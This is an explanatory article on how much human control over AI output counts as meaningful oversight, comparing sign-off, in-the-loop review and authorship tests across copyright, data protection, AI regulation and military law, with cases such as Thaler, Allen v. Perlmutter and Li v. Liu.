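# How Much Human Control over an AI Output Counts as Meaningful Oversight

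## What control, oversight and sign-off mean

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's power to determine or change what an AI system produces or does. Several bodies of law require some form of it. An illustrator who uses an image generator must have some control over the picture to hold a copyright in it. A bank that scores loan applicants by computer may need human control over the process to comply with European data protection law. Military lawyers argue over how much control a commander must keep over a weapon that selects its own targets. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Lawyers in these fields all use the terms control, oversight, intervention and review, but they do not always mean the same things by them.

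A business letter can illustrate the difference between control, oversight and sign-off. Suppose an insurance company uses a language model to draft replies to water damage claims, and one draft refuses a claim. A manager opens the draft and clicks "approve", and the letter goes out under the manager's name.

The manager has control if he or she could have changed the letter, by rewriting it or granting the claim, for example. Oversight means watching and checking a system with the ability to correct or stop it. The manager exercises oversight by comparing the refusal with the policy and the photographs while able to hold the letter back. Sign-off is the recorded approval before an output takes effect, here the time-stamped click. Responsibility means having to answer for the result when the customer complains or sues.

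A person can have control, oversight or sign-off without the other two. A manager who has to clear four hundred drafts in a morning, with no access to the claim files, still signs off and carries responsibility but exercises hardly any oversight. This is nominal sign-off, which means approval without the time, information, skill or authority to refuse on good grounds. The engineer who set the system to refuse every claim filed after thirty days had more control over those refusals than the manager did, though the customer will never see the engineer's name.

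Researchers disagree about where control ends and oversight begins. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) borrow a definition of control from research on company boards, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". They place control before or during a system's operation, where it prevents failures, and most oversight afterwards or at the level of policy. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight more broadly, so that overseers both monitor a system and intervene when its outputs create a risk. A manager who stops a bad letter drafted by the system from being sent is therefore exercising control under the first definition and oversight under the second. The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because Manheim and Homewood accept that oversight cannot prevent a failure unless the overseer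 has some control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control by goals instead. People are in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The manager without the claim files can still decide and intervene, but lacks the sensing part. The paper also holds that control can be lost at one level and kept at another. The manager may have lost control of the wording of individual letters while the company keeps firm control of how much it pays out each year.

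### The acts by which a person shapes an output

A person can affect an AI output at many points, and legal tests differ on which points count. Most of the ways to affect an output fall under seven acts.

| Act | What the manager does | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing | Tells the model what the letter should convey, and in what tone | The request, but not directly the wording that comes back |
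| Choosing | Picks one of five drafts | Which of the existing drafts the company uses |
| Editing | Rewrites the paragraph that gives the reasons | The exact words of that paragraph |
| Setting limits in advance | Bars the system from refusing claims above a certain sum | What the system may do in cases nobody has seen yet |
| Reviewing | Compares the draft with the policy and the file | Whether anyone notices a fault |
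| Approving | Releases the letter | Whether the letter takes effect |
| Stopping | Holds the letter, or shuts the system down after a run of bad refusals | Whether the harm happens or continues |

The table leaves out answering for the result because that doesn't change any letter, although a manager who expects to answer for mistakes may review more carefully. Real jobs combine several of the acts. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes overseers who check accuracy, ask for explanations, adapt outputs and take manual control when a system fails.

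Limits set in advance are easy to overlook because nobody is present when they operate. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver cannot step in fast enough to correct the braking, but someone can adjust the trigger distance or sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count this as human involvement in the running system only if people can inspect how the car behaves and revise the settings. Otherwise, they treat the settings as part of the design. Manheim and Homewood point out that limits suffice without a person watching only when engineers have formalised every relevant scenario, as they routinely do for a fuel injector pump. Limits alone would therefore not suffice for an insurer's letters, because nobody can formalise every letter it might send.

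### In the loop, on the loop, and AI agents

A human in the loop must approve each action before the system can take it. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. Baum and Laux compare the first arrangement to a gate and the second to a switch. If the insurer's letters wait until the manager clicks, the manager is in the loop. If they go out after ten minutes unless the manager objects, the manager is on the loop. The screen may look almost the same in both cases, but if the manager falls asleep, letters go out only in the second.

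Some writers also describe a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews performance in aggregate. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), requiring a human to approve each decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest of these arrangements, and it turns into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions rises.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person supplies feedback or labels for training. These different origins explain some of the confusion around the phrase. For example, someone who labels training images is "in the loop" in the machine-learning sense but has no say over what the finished system does.

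One person can also hold several positions at once. In another of Baum and Laux's examples, a driver is in the loop for lane changes because they must confirm each one, while the car chooses the route unless the driver overrides it. So the question "is there a human in the loop?" can be answered only for a specific decision.

That becomes harder with an AI agent, which plans and takes a series of actions with tools, whereas a chatbot gives one answer to one request. An agent at the insurer might read the claim, look up the policy, write the refusal, send it and close the file. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which the model infers a next step, calls a tool, observes the result and uses it to choose the following step. The software around the model, which engineers call a harness, holds its instructions, memory, passwords and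 approval gates. Much of the human control over an agent therefore depends on the harness, and a company can widen or narrow an agent's powers without changing the model.

Zhu and Cai arrange those powers on a scale from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions that a person approves, to changing things directly. They also warn that an available takeover button does not prove that control is effective. One reason, according to Mitchell and colleagues, is that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them while also trying to get their own work done.

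### Why each body of law requires a person

US copyright law rests on Congress's constitutional power to give authors exclusive rights in their writings for a limited time. In an 1884 case about whether a photograph could have an author, the Supreme Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin". A copyright examiner therefore asks who originated a work's expressive elements, meaning its particular words, shapes, sounds or composition as opposed to its ideas. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) states the Office's position that copyright does not protect material where a person had too little control over those elements. Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, explained in the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that protecting expression determined by a machine would undermine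 the constitutional goals of copyright.

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested the requirement by naming his system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author of a picture. The Office refused to register the picture, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Thaler in March 2025 (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2025). The ruling may change little in practice. According to Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the case, also titled *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the court left room for protecting works that people make with AI, so long as the applicant names a person as the author. If no person qualifies as the author, the only consequence is that nobody owns the picture.

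Much more is at stake in the law of war, which requires the people who plan and carry out an attack to distinguish fighters from civilians and to hold back when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Lawyers want to know whether an attack was lawful and who answers for it if it was not. Diplomats and scholars call the control that people should keep over the use of force "meaningful human control", but they have not agreed on a definition. *Humanwashing* (2026) discusses three problems that the philosopher Linda Eggert raises about the phrase: compliance with the law, the dignity of the people under attack, and responsibility. A person's approval might help with one of these without helping with the others. If an officer approves a strike, for example, there is someone to blame, but the approval itself does not make the choice of target more accurate.

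In data protection law, human oversight protects the person affected by a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest "solely on automated processing". The best-known official reading of that article is in *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party, which was the EU's independent advisory body on privacy. According to a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, human intervention must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. Privacy lawyers call this "meaningful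 human involvement", and its purpose is to ensure that someone who could have decided otherwise has considered the person's case.

AI regulation has the broader aim of reducing harm. Gaube and colleagues read Article 14 of the AI Act as a way to deal with the risks that remain after technical safeguards are in place. Under the article, overseers should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite signs that it is wrong. Baum and Laux see a sharp contrast with the GDPR. They argue that Article 22, as worded, concerns whether a person was present in the decision, whereas Article 14 concerns whether the person was effective as an overseer. The Working Party's insistence on authority and competence narrows that gap considerably, but it appears in guidance rather than in the text of Article 22.

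### Tests of process and tests of product

An examiner or judge deciding whether a person controlled an output can look at the process, meaning what the person did, or at the product, meaning what in the output came from the person. These two tests can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a manager has to approve an AI-drafted letter refusing a customer's claim. If the manager spends an hour with the claim file, finds the refusal correct and releases the letter unchanged, the review was thorough, but nothing in the letter came from the manager. If the manager instead rewrites the whole letter because the tone was cold, without ever opening the file, the wording is the manager's, but nobody has considered the claim.

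Copyright depends heavily on the finished work. The U.S. Copyright Office considers both the work and how it was made, but it protects only human expression that people can perceive in the result, and US courts don't recognize copyright based on effort alone. The photographer in the 1884 case won because he had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and draperies, and those choices were visible in the picture.

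The output is a poor guide to human oversight of decisions about people. Baum and Laux consider an overseer who watches and deliberately leaves an output alone. This overseer has no causal effect on that output but would have caught a defective one, and much of good oversight consists of this kind of watching. Regulators therefore have to ask what the reviewer saw, how much time the reviewer had and whether the reviewer could refuse. The same holds for a military attack, which leaves no text or picture to examine for the commander's contribution. Lawyers can only reconstruct what the commander knew, decided and could still have stopped.

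Gaube and colleagues propose instead to judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This test comes closest to the AI Act's purpose. But no one can tell from one letter or one loan decision whether oversight meets it, so a regulator would need records of many cases, and those records would be little help to a customer who had received a single refusal.

These differences leave two questions open. The first is whether any one amount of human control would satisfy a copyright examiner, a privacy regulator and a military lawyer. If so, companies could build a single approval step and rely on it everywhere. The laws' different purposes are a reason to doubt it, because the hour with the claim file that ought to satisfy a privacy regulator earns no copyright.

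The other question is whether sign-off is oversight. A required approval gives the approver real power, since nothing happens without it. But Baum and Laux argue that a person who clicks "approve" on every decision without judgment is not an overseer, and Manheim and Homewood call the approval of a predetermined decision a "veneer" of oversight. Gaube and colleagues fear an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. *Humanwashing* observes that when a rule exempts systems in which a person plays some part, companies have a commercial incentive to claim a human in the loop without giving details.

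## Instructing a system: when prompts make the user an author

Most people who use a generative model only instruct it, by typing a prompt, looking at the result and trying again with different words. In the United States, the Copyright Office holds that this does not make them authors, however many times they try. An artist in Colorado challenged that position in court in 2024. A Beijing court accepted prompting as authorship in 2023. British law can give a picture a copyright owner even when it has no human author.

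### Ideas, expression and the camera

US copyright covers "original works of authorship" that a person has fixed in some lasting form, such as paper or a computer file. Originality is easy to show, because the Supreme Court required only a minimal degree of creativity in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory. But the Court also held that copyright covers only the parts of a work that originated with the author. It rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which hard work alone could justify protection.

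Copyright does not cover ideas. Anyone may paint a lighthouse in a storm, and the painter owns only the expression, such as the lighthouse's particular outline, the waves and the light in the windows. The prompt "a lighthouse in a storm, in oils" would fit thousands of paintings, so an examiner has to decide whether the person who typed it contributed anything more specific than the idea.

Courts faced a similar problem when photography was new. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), a company that had copied a photograph of Oscar Wilde argued that the photograph had no author because a machine had made it. The Supreme Court accepted that some photographs might be mere mechanical reproductions, but held that this one had an author because Napoleon Sarony had chosen the pose and costume, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out Wilde's expression. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota*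 (2008), Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, explained that under that ruling copyright protects a photograph only to the extent that it reflects the photographer's own decisions about pose, lighting, background and the like.

### Commissioning a work from someone else

Sarony arranged the scene in his own studio. A person who writes prompts looks more like a client who commissions a work, so the Copyright Office relies heavily on cases about commissions.

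The best known case is *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (*CCNV v. Reid*, 1989). A charity conceived a sculpture and asked an artist, James Earl Reid, to make it. The Supreme Court wrote that, as a general rule, the author is "the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". That definition now appears in almost every discussion of AI authorship, though the parties were mostly arguing over whether Reid had worked as an employee. The Court left it to the lower courts to decide whether the charity was a co-author.

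Other courts have ruled more directly on the client's contribution. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what tasks a piece of software should perform and how it should sort data. The court held that she was not an author because she had only described what her company wanted. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a home builder contributed more, giving the draftsman a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan and approving the finished drawings, but the court held that the builder was not an author either.

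*Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991) reached the opposite result. Andrien had compiled a set of maps and given them to a printing firm to combine into one. He directed the work in specific detail, and the printer did not change the substance of what he had compiled, so he could be the author without doing the printing himself. The court added the condition that whoever carries out the work must be doing "rote or mechanical transcription".

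The same distinction applies to ordinary office work. A manager who dictates a letter word for word is its author, even though a typist typed it. If the manager only says "refuse the claim, but politely", the typist is the author. A language model can take the typist's place in either case. Someone who asks it to correct the spelling in a finished letter keeps the copyright, while someone who asks it for a polite refusal has supplied only an idea.

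### The Copyright Office's rule on prompts

The U.S. Copyright Office applied these cases to AI in its January 2025 report on copyrightability. It had received more than 10,000 public comments on AI, about half of them on this subject. Most commenters who discussed prompts agreed that a simple prompt is not enough to make the user an author, but they disagreed about detailed ones. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, argued that a person whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception should count as its author. Universal Music Group compared the prompter to someone who asks a musician friend for a pretty love song in a major key and then claims to co-own it.

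The Office concluded that prompts alone do not provide enough control, "given current generally available technology". Its main evidence is the gap between what people ask for and what they get. The Office asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and added many instructions about lighting, focus and lens. The picture included the glasses and the pipe but not the highly detailed wood the Office had requested. The software determined the cat's breed, pose and facial expression, which the prompt did not specify, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different cat.

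The Office gives two reasons why revising a prompt many times makes no difference: copyright doesn't reward effort, and a revised prompt, in its view, works just like a first prompt. Revising is "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. The Office adds that some systems rewrite the user's prompt internally before generating anything, as ChatGPT did for the image model DALL·E 3, so the words that produce the picture may not be the user's.

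The gaps in a prompt are better evidence of the user's limited control than the variation between runs. They show directly which features the user did not decide, whereas much of the variation can be removed. An image generator typically starts from random visual noise, and a number called a seed fixes that noise. The U.S. Copyright Office itself notes that Midjourney users who repeat a prompt with the same seed get nearly identical images. A user can therefore remove most of the randomness and still have no say over the breed of the cat.

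The Office appears to agree, since it accepts that people can be authors of results they could not foresee, as long as they had enough control over how those results were made. It applies this reasoning to Jackson Pollock, whom several commenters had cited as a painter who relied on chance. Pollock could not predict where every drop would land, but he chose the colours, the number of layers and the texture, and he placed the paint with the movements of his own body.

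The rule is an agency's reading of the law, and the Office tied it to the technology of the time. As Mayer Brown (2026) notes, the report also recognises that courts will give further guidance on how the human authorship requirement applies to particular uses of AI.

### What Thaler left open

The courts have so far given little guidance on when prompts make the user an author. When the appeals judges ruled against Stephen Thaler and his Creativity Machine, they relied mainly on the wording of the Copyright Act. Some of its provisions make no sense if the author is a machine. For example, a copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower or children.

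In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Thaler then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether AI output can have copyright "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". On 2 March 2026 the Court declined to hear the case, which left the lower ruling in place but did not endorse its reasoning. According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), the appeals court had said that it was not deciding how much human direction is enough when a person uses AI as a tool. Thaler had claimed no human contribution, so he could hardly have raised that point.

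### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen, by contrast, claims to have contributed a great deal. In 2022 he won first place in the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an elaborate scene he made with the image generator Midjourney. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its brief in the lawsuit that followed, gives the fullest account of what happened next.

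Allen applied to register the picture on 21 September 2022, naming himself as its only author and not mentioning AI. The prize had attracted national press coverage, and the Office found out that he had used Midjourney. An examiner asked for the exact prompts. Allen declined, later comparing sharing them to explaining a magic trick, and gave a general description instead. He said the prompts covered the subject, type of scene, genre, tone, colours, composition, period style and degree of realism.

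He said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned a grid of four images. He used its "variations" feature to get four more in the style of one he liked, and eventually accepted one as the basis of the work. He then corrected flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the picture with other software.

The Office refused registration in December 2022 and confirmed its refusal twice in 2023, according to the timeline in McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*. It was willing to consider registering Allen's own changes to the image if he disclaimed the part Midjourney had generated, but he wanted the whole image registered and sued in September 2024.

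#### Allen as a client

The government mainly argues that Allen was like an art collector who commissions a painting. The collector gives general directions, looks at several attempts and accepts one, but isn't the painter. On this view, Allen supplied ideas and approved a result, and Midjourney turned the ideas into expression.

Allen sees the same facts as creative direction. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) summarises his motion, in which he argues that he used more than 600 prompts to realise a specific mental picture and that *Sarony* protects this sort of creative decision. He also cites a law review article according to which Sarony himself relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera. If that is true, the founding case on photographs gave the copyright to a man who was largely giving instructions. The government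 replies that the Supreme Court did not consider this help, which is correct as a matter of precedent. Sarony's position also differed from Allen's in practice, because he could have moved Wilde's arm himself, or told an assistant to do it and watched it happen.

The comparison with a commission has a weakness that the government does not discuss. In the older cases, judges were choosing between two people, so when the client lost, the programmer or draftsman could still be the author. If Allen loses, the image that Midjourney generated has no author. That doesn't make Allen the author, but the commission cases never had to decide whether a client's detailed directions might be enough for authorship when nobody else has a claim.

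The Office's 2025 report also treats the comparison with some caution. It says that a client can oversee, direct and understand a human artist's contribution, and that the two may become joint authors. An AI system cannot be a joint author, and its user cannot supervise it in the same way. This makes the prompter's position weaker than the client's, at least on control over how the instructions are carried out, which is what matters to the Office.

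#### Twelve owls and a lucky photograph

The U.S. Copyright Office quotes Midjourney's instructions to users as evidence of how little the prompts controlled the image. The company warned that its software did not understand grammar or sentence structure as people do, that anything the user left out would be "randomized", and that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

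The brief also describes images generated from a prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears in front of a rainbow. Several of the bunnies had upright ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy. Another prompt, "celadon owl pitcher", produced twelve images. All showed a green ceramic pitcher in the shape of an owl, but they differed in the form of the pitcher, the shade of green, the colour of the eyes and much else. The government argues that if the same words lead to twelve different works, the person who typed them cannot be the one who turned the idea into expression.

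Allen answers that photographers rely on chance too. A street photographer does not plan the pigeon that flies into the frame, but still owns the photograph. In his motion, Allen calls unforeseen results a cornerstone of the creative process and accuses the Office of policing an artist's methods. According to IP & Media Law Updates, he complains that the Office holds AI users to a standard of precise control that it has never applied to anyone else. Allen says that applying this standard consistently would invalidate the copyright in many works the Office has already registered.

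The government denies that randomness by itself rules out copyright. It treats randomness as evidence of how much of the picture came from the software. It also points out that photographers do not own everything in their photographs. Their copyright covers what they decided. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), the photograph showed a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders outside a church, and the court held that the copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church against a blue sky.

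That is a good answer to the charge of a double standard, but it also suggests that examiners should consider each element of a work separately. A photographer with a lucky shot still gets a copyright in the framing and the exposure. An examiner could likewise ask whether any feature of Allen's picture, such as the arrangement of the figures, came from a specific instruction.

The owls are not enough to settle that, because they come from a three-word prompt, which leaves most of the picture open. A fairer experiment would be to run Allen's final prompt twelve times and see which features stayed the same, but he has not disclosed it. His case rests on the control he exercised through his words, and the prompt is the best evidence of that control.

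The government goes further and argues that no written description of a complex image could ever be detailed enough, since it will always leave out important elements. That argument would also count against Sarony, who did not decide how every thread in the draperies fell. Under *Meshwerks*, the test is whether the picture reflects enough of the person's decisions. The judge in Allen's case has to follow that ruling because it comes from the federal appeals court that covers Colorado. *Meshwerks* does not help Allen with his 624 attempts, though, because the court also held that skilled and even creative labour in the process does not guarantee a copyright in the product. The number is also ambiguous. Allen presents it as proof of his persistence in pursuing a vision, and the government presents it as proof that the software kept failing to deliver that vision.

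#### What the Colorado court can decide

The two sides finished their written arguments early in 2026, and McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter. On 7 July, Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) still described Allen as asking the court to overturn the refusal, with no decision yet.

The ruling may be narrower than either side would like. Allen sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary or contrary to law. The judge must form an independent view of what the Copyright Act means, but should accept the U.S. Copyright Office's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. How much control Midjourney gave its users in 2022 is largely a question of fact. The Office argues that even if Allen wins, the judge could only send the application back for reconsideration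 and could not order the Office to register the picture. Allen could therefore win without a court holding that prompts are enough to make a user an author.

### When prompts control more

The U.S. Copyright Office says in a footnote that Allen's case "does not concern newer generation AI models", released from early 2025, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. It says there is no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. Each time, he could only accept the whole image or reject it and try again.

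Suppose an illustrator asks a newer model for a lighthouse in a storm, then tells it to move the tower to the left, lower the horizon, put out the lamp and turn the nearest wave towards the viewer. The model makes each change and leaves the rest of the picture alone. Each instruction builds on the previous result, so she is no longer generating pictures until chance produces one she likes. Some of her instructions resemble the decisions about pose and light that made Sarony an author.

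The distinction between idea and expression would still be an obstacle for her. "Lower the horizon" leaves the foam, the brushwork and the stones of the tower to the model. One could try to measure how many possible pictures each instruction rules out. Under existing law, she would most likely hold copyright in some features of the picture, such as the composition, but not in the rest. In the extreme case, under *Andrien*, the whole picture would be hers if the software only carried out what she had specified, because its role would be mechanical.

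The U.S. Copyright Office accepted in 2025 that it might reach a different conclusion if users gained better control over the output. It added that progress could also strengthen the present rule, because systems that automatically improve the user's prompt take decisions away from the user. A model that turns three words into a polished painting gives its user less control than a less capable one that follows forty instructions. An examiner could therefore learn little from a model's date alone and would need to know how the person used it. The Motion Picture Association had warned the Office against any rule that prompts can never be enough to make the user an author, since future prompts might themselves supply the substance of the output.

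In a newer challenge to the rule, Ankit Sahni sued in California in May 2026 after the Office refused to register an image he had made with an AI tool. He had photographed a sunset over a building and told the tool to render it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. His instruction was much shorter than Allen's. According to IP & Media Law Updates, though, his facts may be stronger because he started from his own photograph, which remains recognisable in the result.

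### China: authorship with records

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that a person who had made a picture by prompting was its author. Li used Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator, to make a portrait of a young woman and posted it online. Liu, a blogger, used it without permission to illustrate a poem. The court found that Li had designed the woman's appearance through the prompts, influenced the composition through the technical settings, and adjusted both after seeing the first results. It found that these choices reflected personal aesthetic judgment and treated the software as a tool. The court ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about 70 dollars).

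Li and Allen seem to have worked in much the same way, each revising prompts after looking at the results. The Beijing judges called this adjusting a picture, while the US Copyright Office calls it rolling dice again. Which description fits depends partly on the software and how the person uses it. If the user keeps the seed fixed and changes one phrase, much of the picture often stays the same, so the user can see what the phrase did. If every attempt starts from new random noise, the next picture may have little in common with the last.

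Li also showed the court how changing individual prompts or settings changed the image. The court reasoned that the more specific and unusual a user's description of the elements and composition is, the more the picture expresses that user. A user whose description is neither specific nor unusual does not count as the picture's author.

Later Chinese rulings have required users to prove how much they contributed. In a case reported in 2025, a designer who had used Midjourney to make pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs sued a company over similar chairs. A court in Zhangjiagang ruled against the designer, who had no original records of the creative process and could not reproduce the pictures. The Beijing Internet Court took a similar approach to a dispute over a picture of a cat pendant, in a ruling made public in September 2025. The claimant had offered a reconstruction made afterwards,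 but the court wanted evidence from the time of creation, such as the prompts, the successive versions and the changes between them.

Allen's refusal to disclose his prompts would therefore have been a serious problem in China as well. People who work with image generators have a practical reason to save their prompts, settings and intermediate images. A log proves what a person typed and when, and it can expose a claimant who typed one line and took the first result, but it cannot by itself prove that the prompts determined the picture. One would expect a log of 624 prompts both from a patient artist with a clear vision and from someone who kept generating images until a good one turned up.

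### Japan and the European Union

Japan's copyright statute protects the creative expression of thoughts or feelings. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, said in 2024 guidance that detailed instructions specifying the expression support a user's claim to authorship, while long instructions that contain only ideas do not. The number of attempts makes no difference in itself, but checking each output and revising the prompt in response may help to show a creative contribution.

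That is close to the American reasoning about effort, but it leaves more room for a user who steers the system. In November 2025, police in Chiba referred a man to prosecutors on suspicion of copying another man's AI-generated image. The image's creator said he had entered more than 20,000 prompts. A police referral is not a court ruling, and under the agency's guidance a prosecutor would need to consider the content of those prompts as well as their number.

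EU copyright law requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, meaning it must reflect the author's personality through free and creative choices. In *Painer* (2011), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied this test to a portrait photograph. It said a photographer can make such choices about the background, pose, lighting, framing, angle and developing technique. This list is very similar to the one in *Sarony*. The test does not rule out choices a person makes through a prompt, provided they show in the finished picture.

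A claimant in Prague failed at an earlier stage. He had asked DALL·E for an image of two parties signing a contract in a formal setting, showing only their hands, and he sued a law firm that had used the image on its website. The Municipal Court in Prague rejected the claim in 2023. His only evidence that the image was made on his instructions was his own statement, and the court did not consider the image a work of human authorship. Even with full records, he would have had difficulty pointing to a creative choice in such a general request.

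The Court of Justice returned to the test in *Mio and konektra* (December 2025), two furniture disputes, and held that the creative choices must be visible in the object itself. A court may consider the author's intentions during the creative process, but they are neither necessary nor decisive. Although the judgment is not about AI, its reasoning separates the European test from the recent Chinese rulings, because even perfect records would help a European claimant only if the judge could also find the recorded choices in the picture. Allen would probably have to name those choices one by one.

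### The British rule on computer-generated works

The United Kingdom has a separate rule for works that have no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work is the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Protection lasts fifty years. A claimant has to show that he or she made the arrangements, but not that he or she had creative control over the expression.

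The Act does not specify whether that person is the one who typed the prompt or the company that built and runs the model. The closest precedent is *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), in which the High Court had to decide who was the author of the images shown on screen during a video game of pool. The player had influenced every image by aiming and striking. The judge held that the player's input was not artistic and that the programmer, not the player, had made the necessary arrangements by designing the images and writing the rules that put them together.

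The case is an uncertain guide to prompting, because a prompter does more than aim a cue: the words describe what the picture should contain, and the developer of a modern model has drawn none of the images in advance. A British court would also need a different kind of evidence, because it would ask who chose the software, supplied the inputs, paid for the process and started it.

The Act protects literary and artistic works only if they are original, and courts now usually judge originality by the author's own creative choices. A work without a human author cannot easily meet that test. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government proposed to abolish section 9(3), which protects computer-generated works, unless it received evidence that the rule was useful. The section was still in force at the start of 2026. If Parliament repeals it, British users will have to show their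 own creative choices in the output, as users elsewhere in Europe already do.

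## Choosing, arranging, editing and adopting AI output

Prompts alone do not make anyone an author under US copyright law, but artists may hold copyright in a drawing they fed into a generative model, their arrangement of its pictures, and their changes to those pictures. The copyright covers only that contribution, and anyone may copy the rest. Jason Allen argues that a person can also become the author of an output by looking at it and accepting it, which would be copyright's equivalent of sign-off.

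### A drawing that survives in the output

Many image generators accept pictures as well as words. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses by hand, gave the drawing to Stable Diffusion, and asked for a photorealistic cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), viewers can still see parts of the drawing in the result, *Rose Enigma*, including the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, the arrangement of the stems, and the four leaves.

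The Office registered the picture in 2023, but only for the human drawing that is "clearly perceptible" in it and separable from the rest. Kashtanova gave up any claim to what the model added, such as the background shadows and the three-dimensional look of the lips and rosebuds.

However, the Office refused to register *SURYAST*, the picture Ankit Sahni made from his photograph of a sunset. Ladhani (2026), in *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*, attributes the different outcomes to what a viewer can see. Kashtanova's drawing is recognisable in *Rose Enigma*, but the Office found that the software had changed Sahni's photograph too much for anyone to separate his contribution from the machine's. The Office has no measure of perceptibility, so examiners have to judge it by looking at the work.

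The same rule should help writers. One commenter gave the U.S. Copyright Office the example of an author who uploads a first-person story and asks a model to retell it in the third person. Much of the author's dialogue and phrasing would probably survive, and the author would keep the copyright in those parts.

### Selection and arrangement: Zarya of the Dawn

Kashtanova's earlier case, over the eighteen-page comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, involved a different kind of contribution. Kashtanova wrote the text and made the pictures with Midjourney, using "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. The Office registered the comic without knowing about Midjourney and reopened the case when it found out. In February 2023 it cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one, which covers the text and the selection and arrangement of text and pictures, but not the pictures themselves.

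An editor who compiles an anthology of old poems gets the same kind of copyright, which covers the choice and order of the poems but not the poems themselves. Lawyers call this protection "thin" because other people infringe it only if they copy the choice and order. A rival publisher could not reprint the pages of *Zarya*, but could probably put one of its unedited pictures on a T-shirt.

Selection and arrangement need some creativity, but very little. The Copyright Office generally refuses to register a compilation of only two or three elements. Guan, in *Reconstructing Originality in Human–AI Collaboration under US Copyright Law*, suggests that picking twelve images from 180 variants and arranging them in a deliberate visual rhythm across two pages would usually be enough. A single output on its own would not be enough. This rule therefore doesn't help Allen, who chose one image from a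 great many and had nothing to arrange it with.

In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), the court protected a book that believers attributed to celestial beings. As Blaszczyk recounts in *Posthuman Copyright*, the court held that copyright requires some human creativity, and found it in the people who had chosen the questions for the beings and organised the answers. The court protected the book as a compilation. Putting questions to a non-human source seems much like prompting, but the questions were only part of the human contribution.

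### Editing: A Single Piece of American Cheese

A person who changes an AI output can own the changes if they go beyond technical correction. As with any new version of an old work, the result must differ from the original in more than a trivial way. Sharpening a picture or balancing its colours is not enough, and the Office's Review Board held in Sahni's case that choosing the strength of a filter is not enough either. Guan thinks that moving figures to redirect the viewer's eye, repainting the light and shadow, or combining parts of several outputs would be enough.

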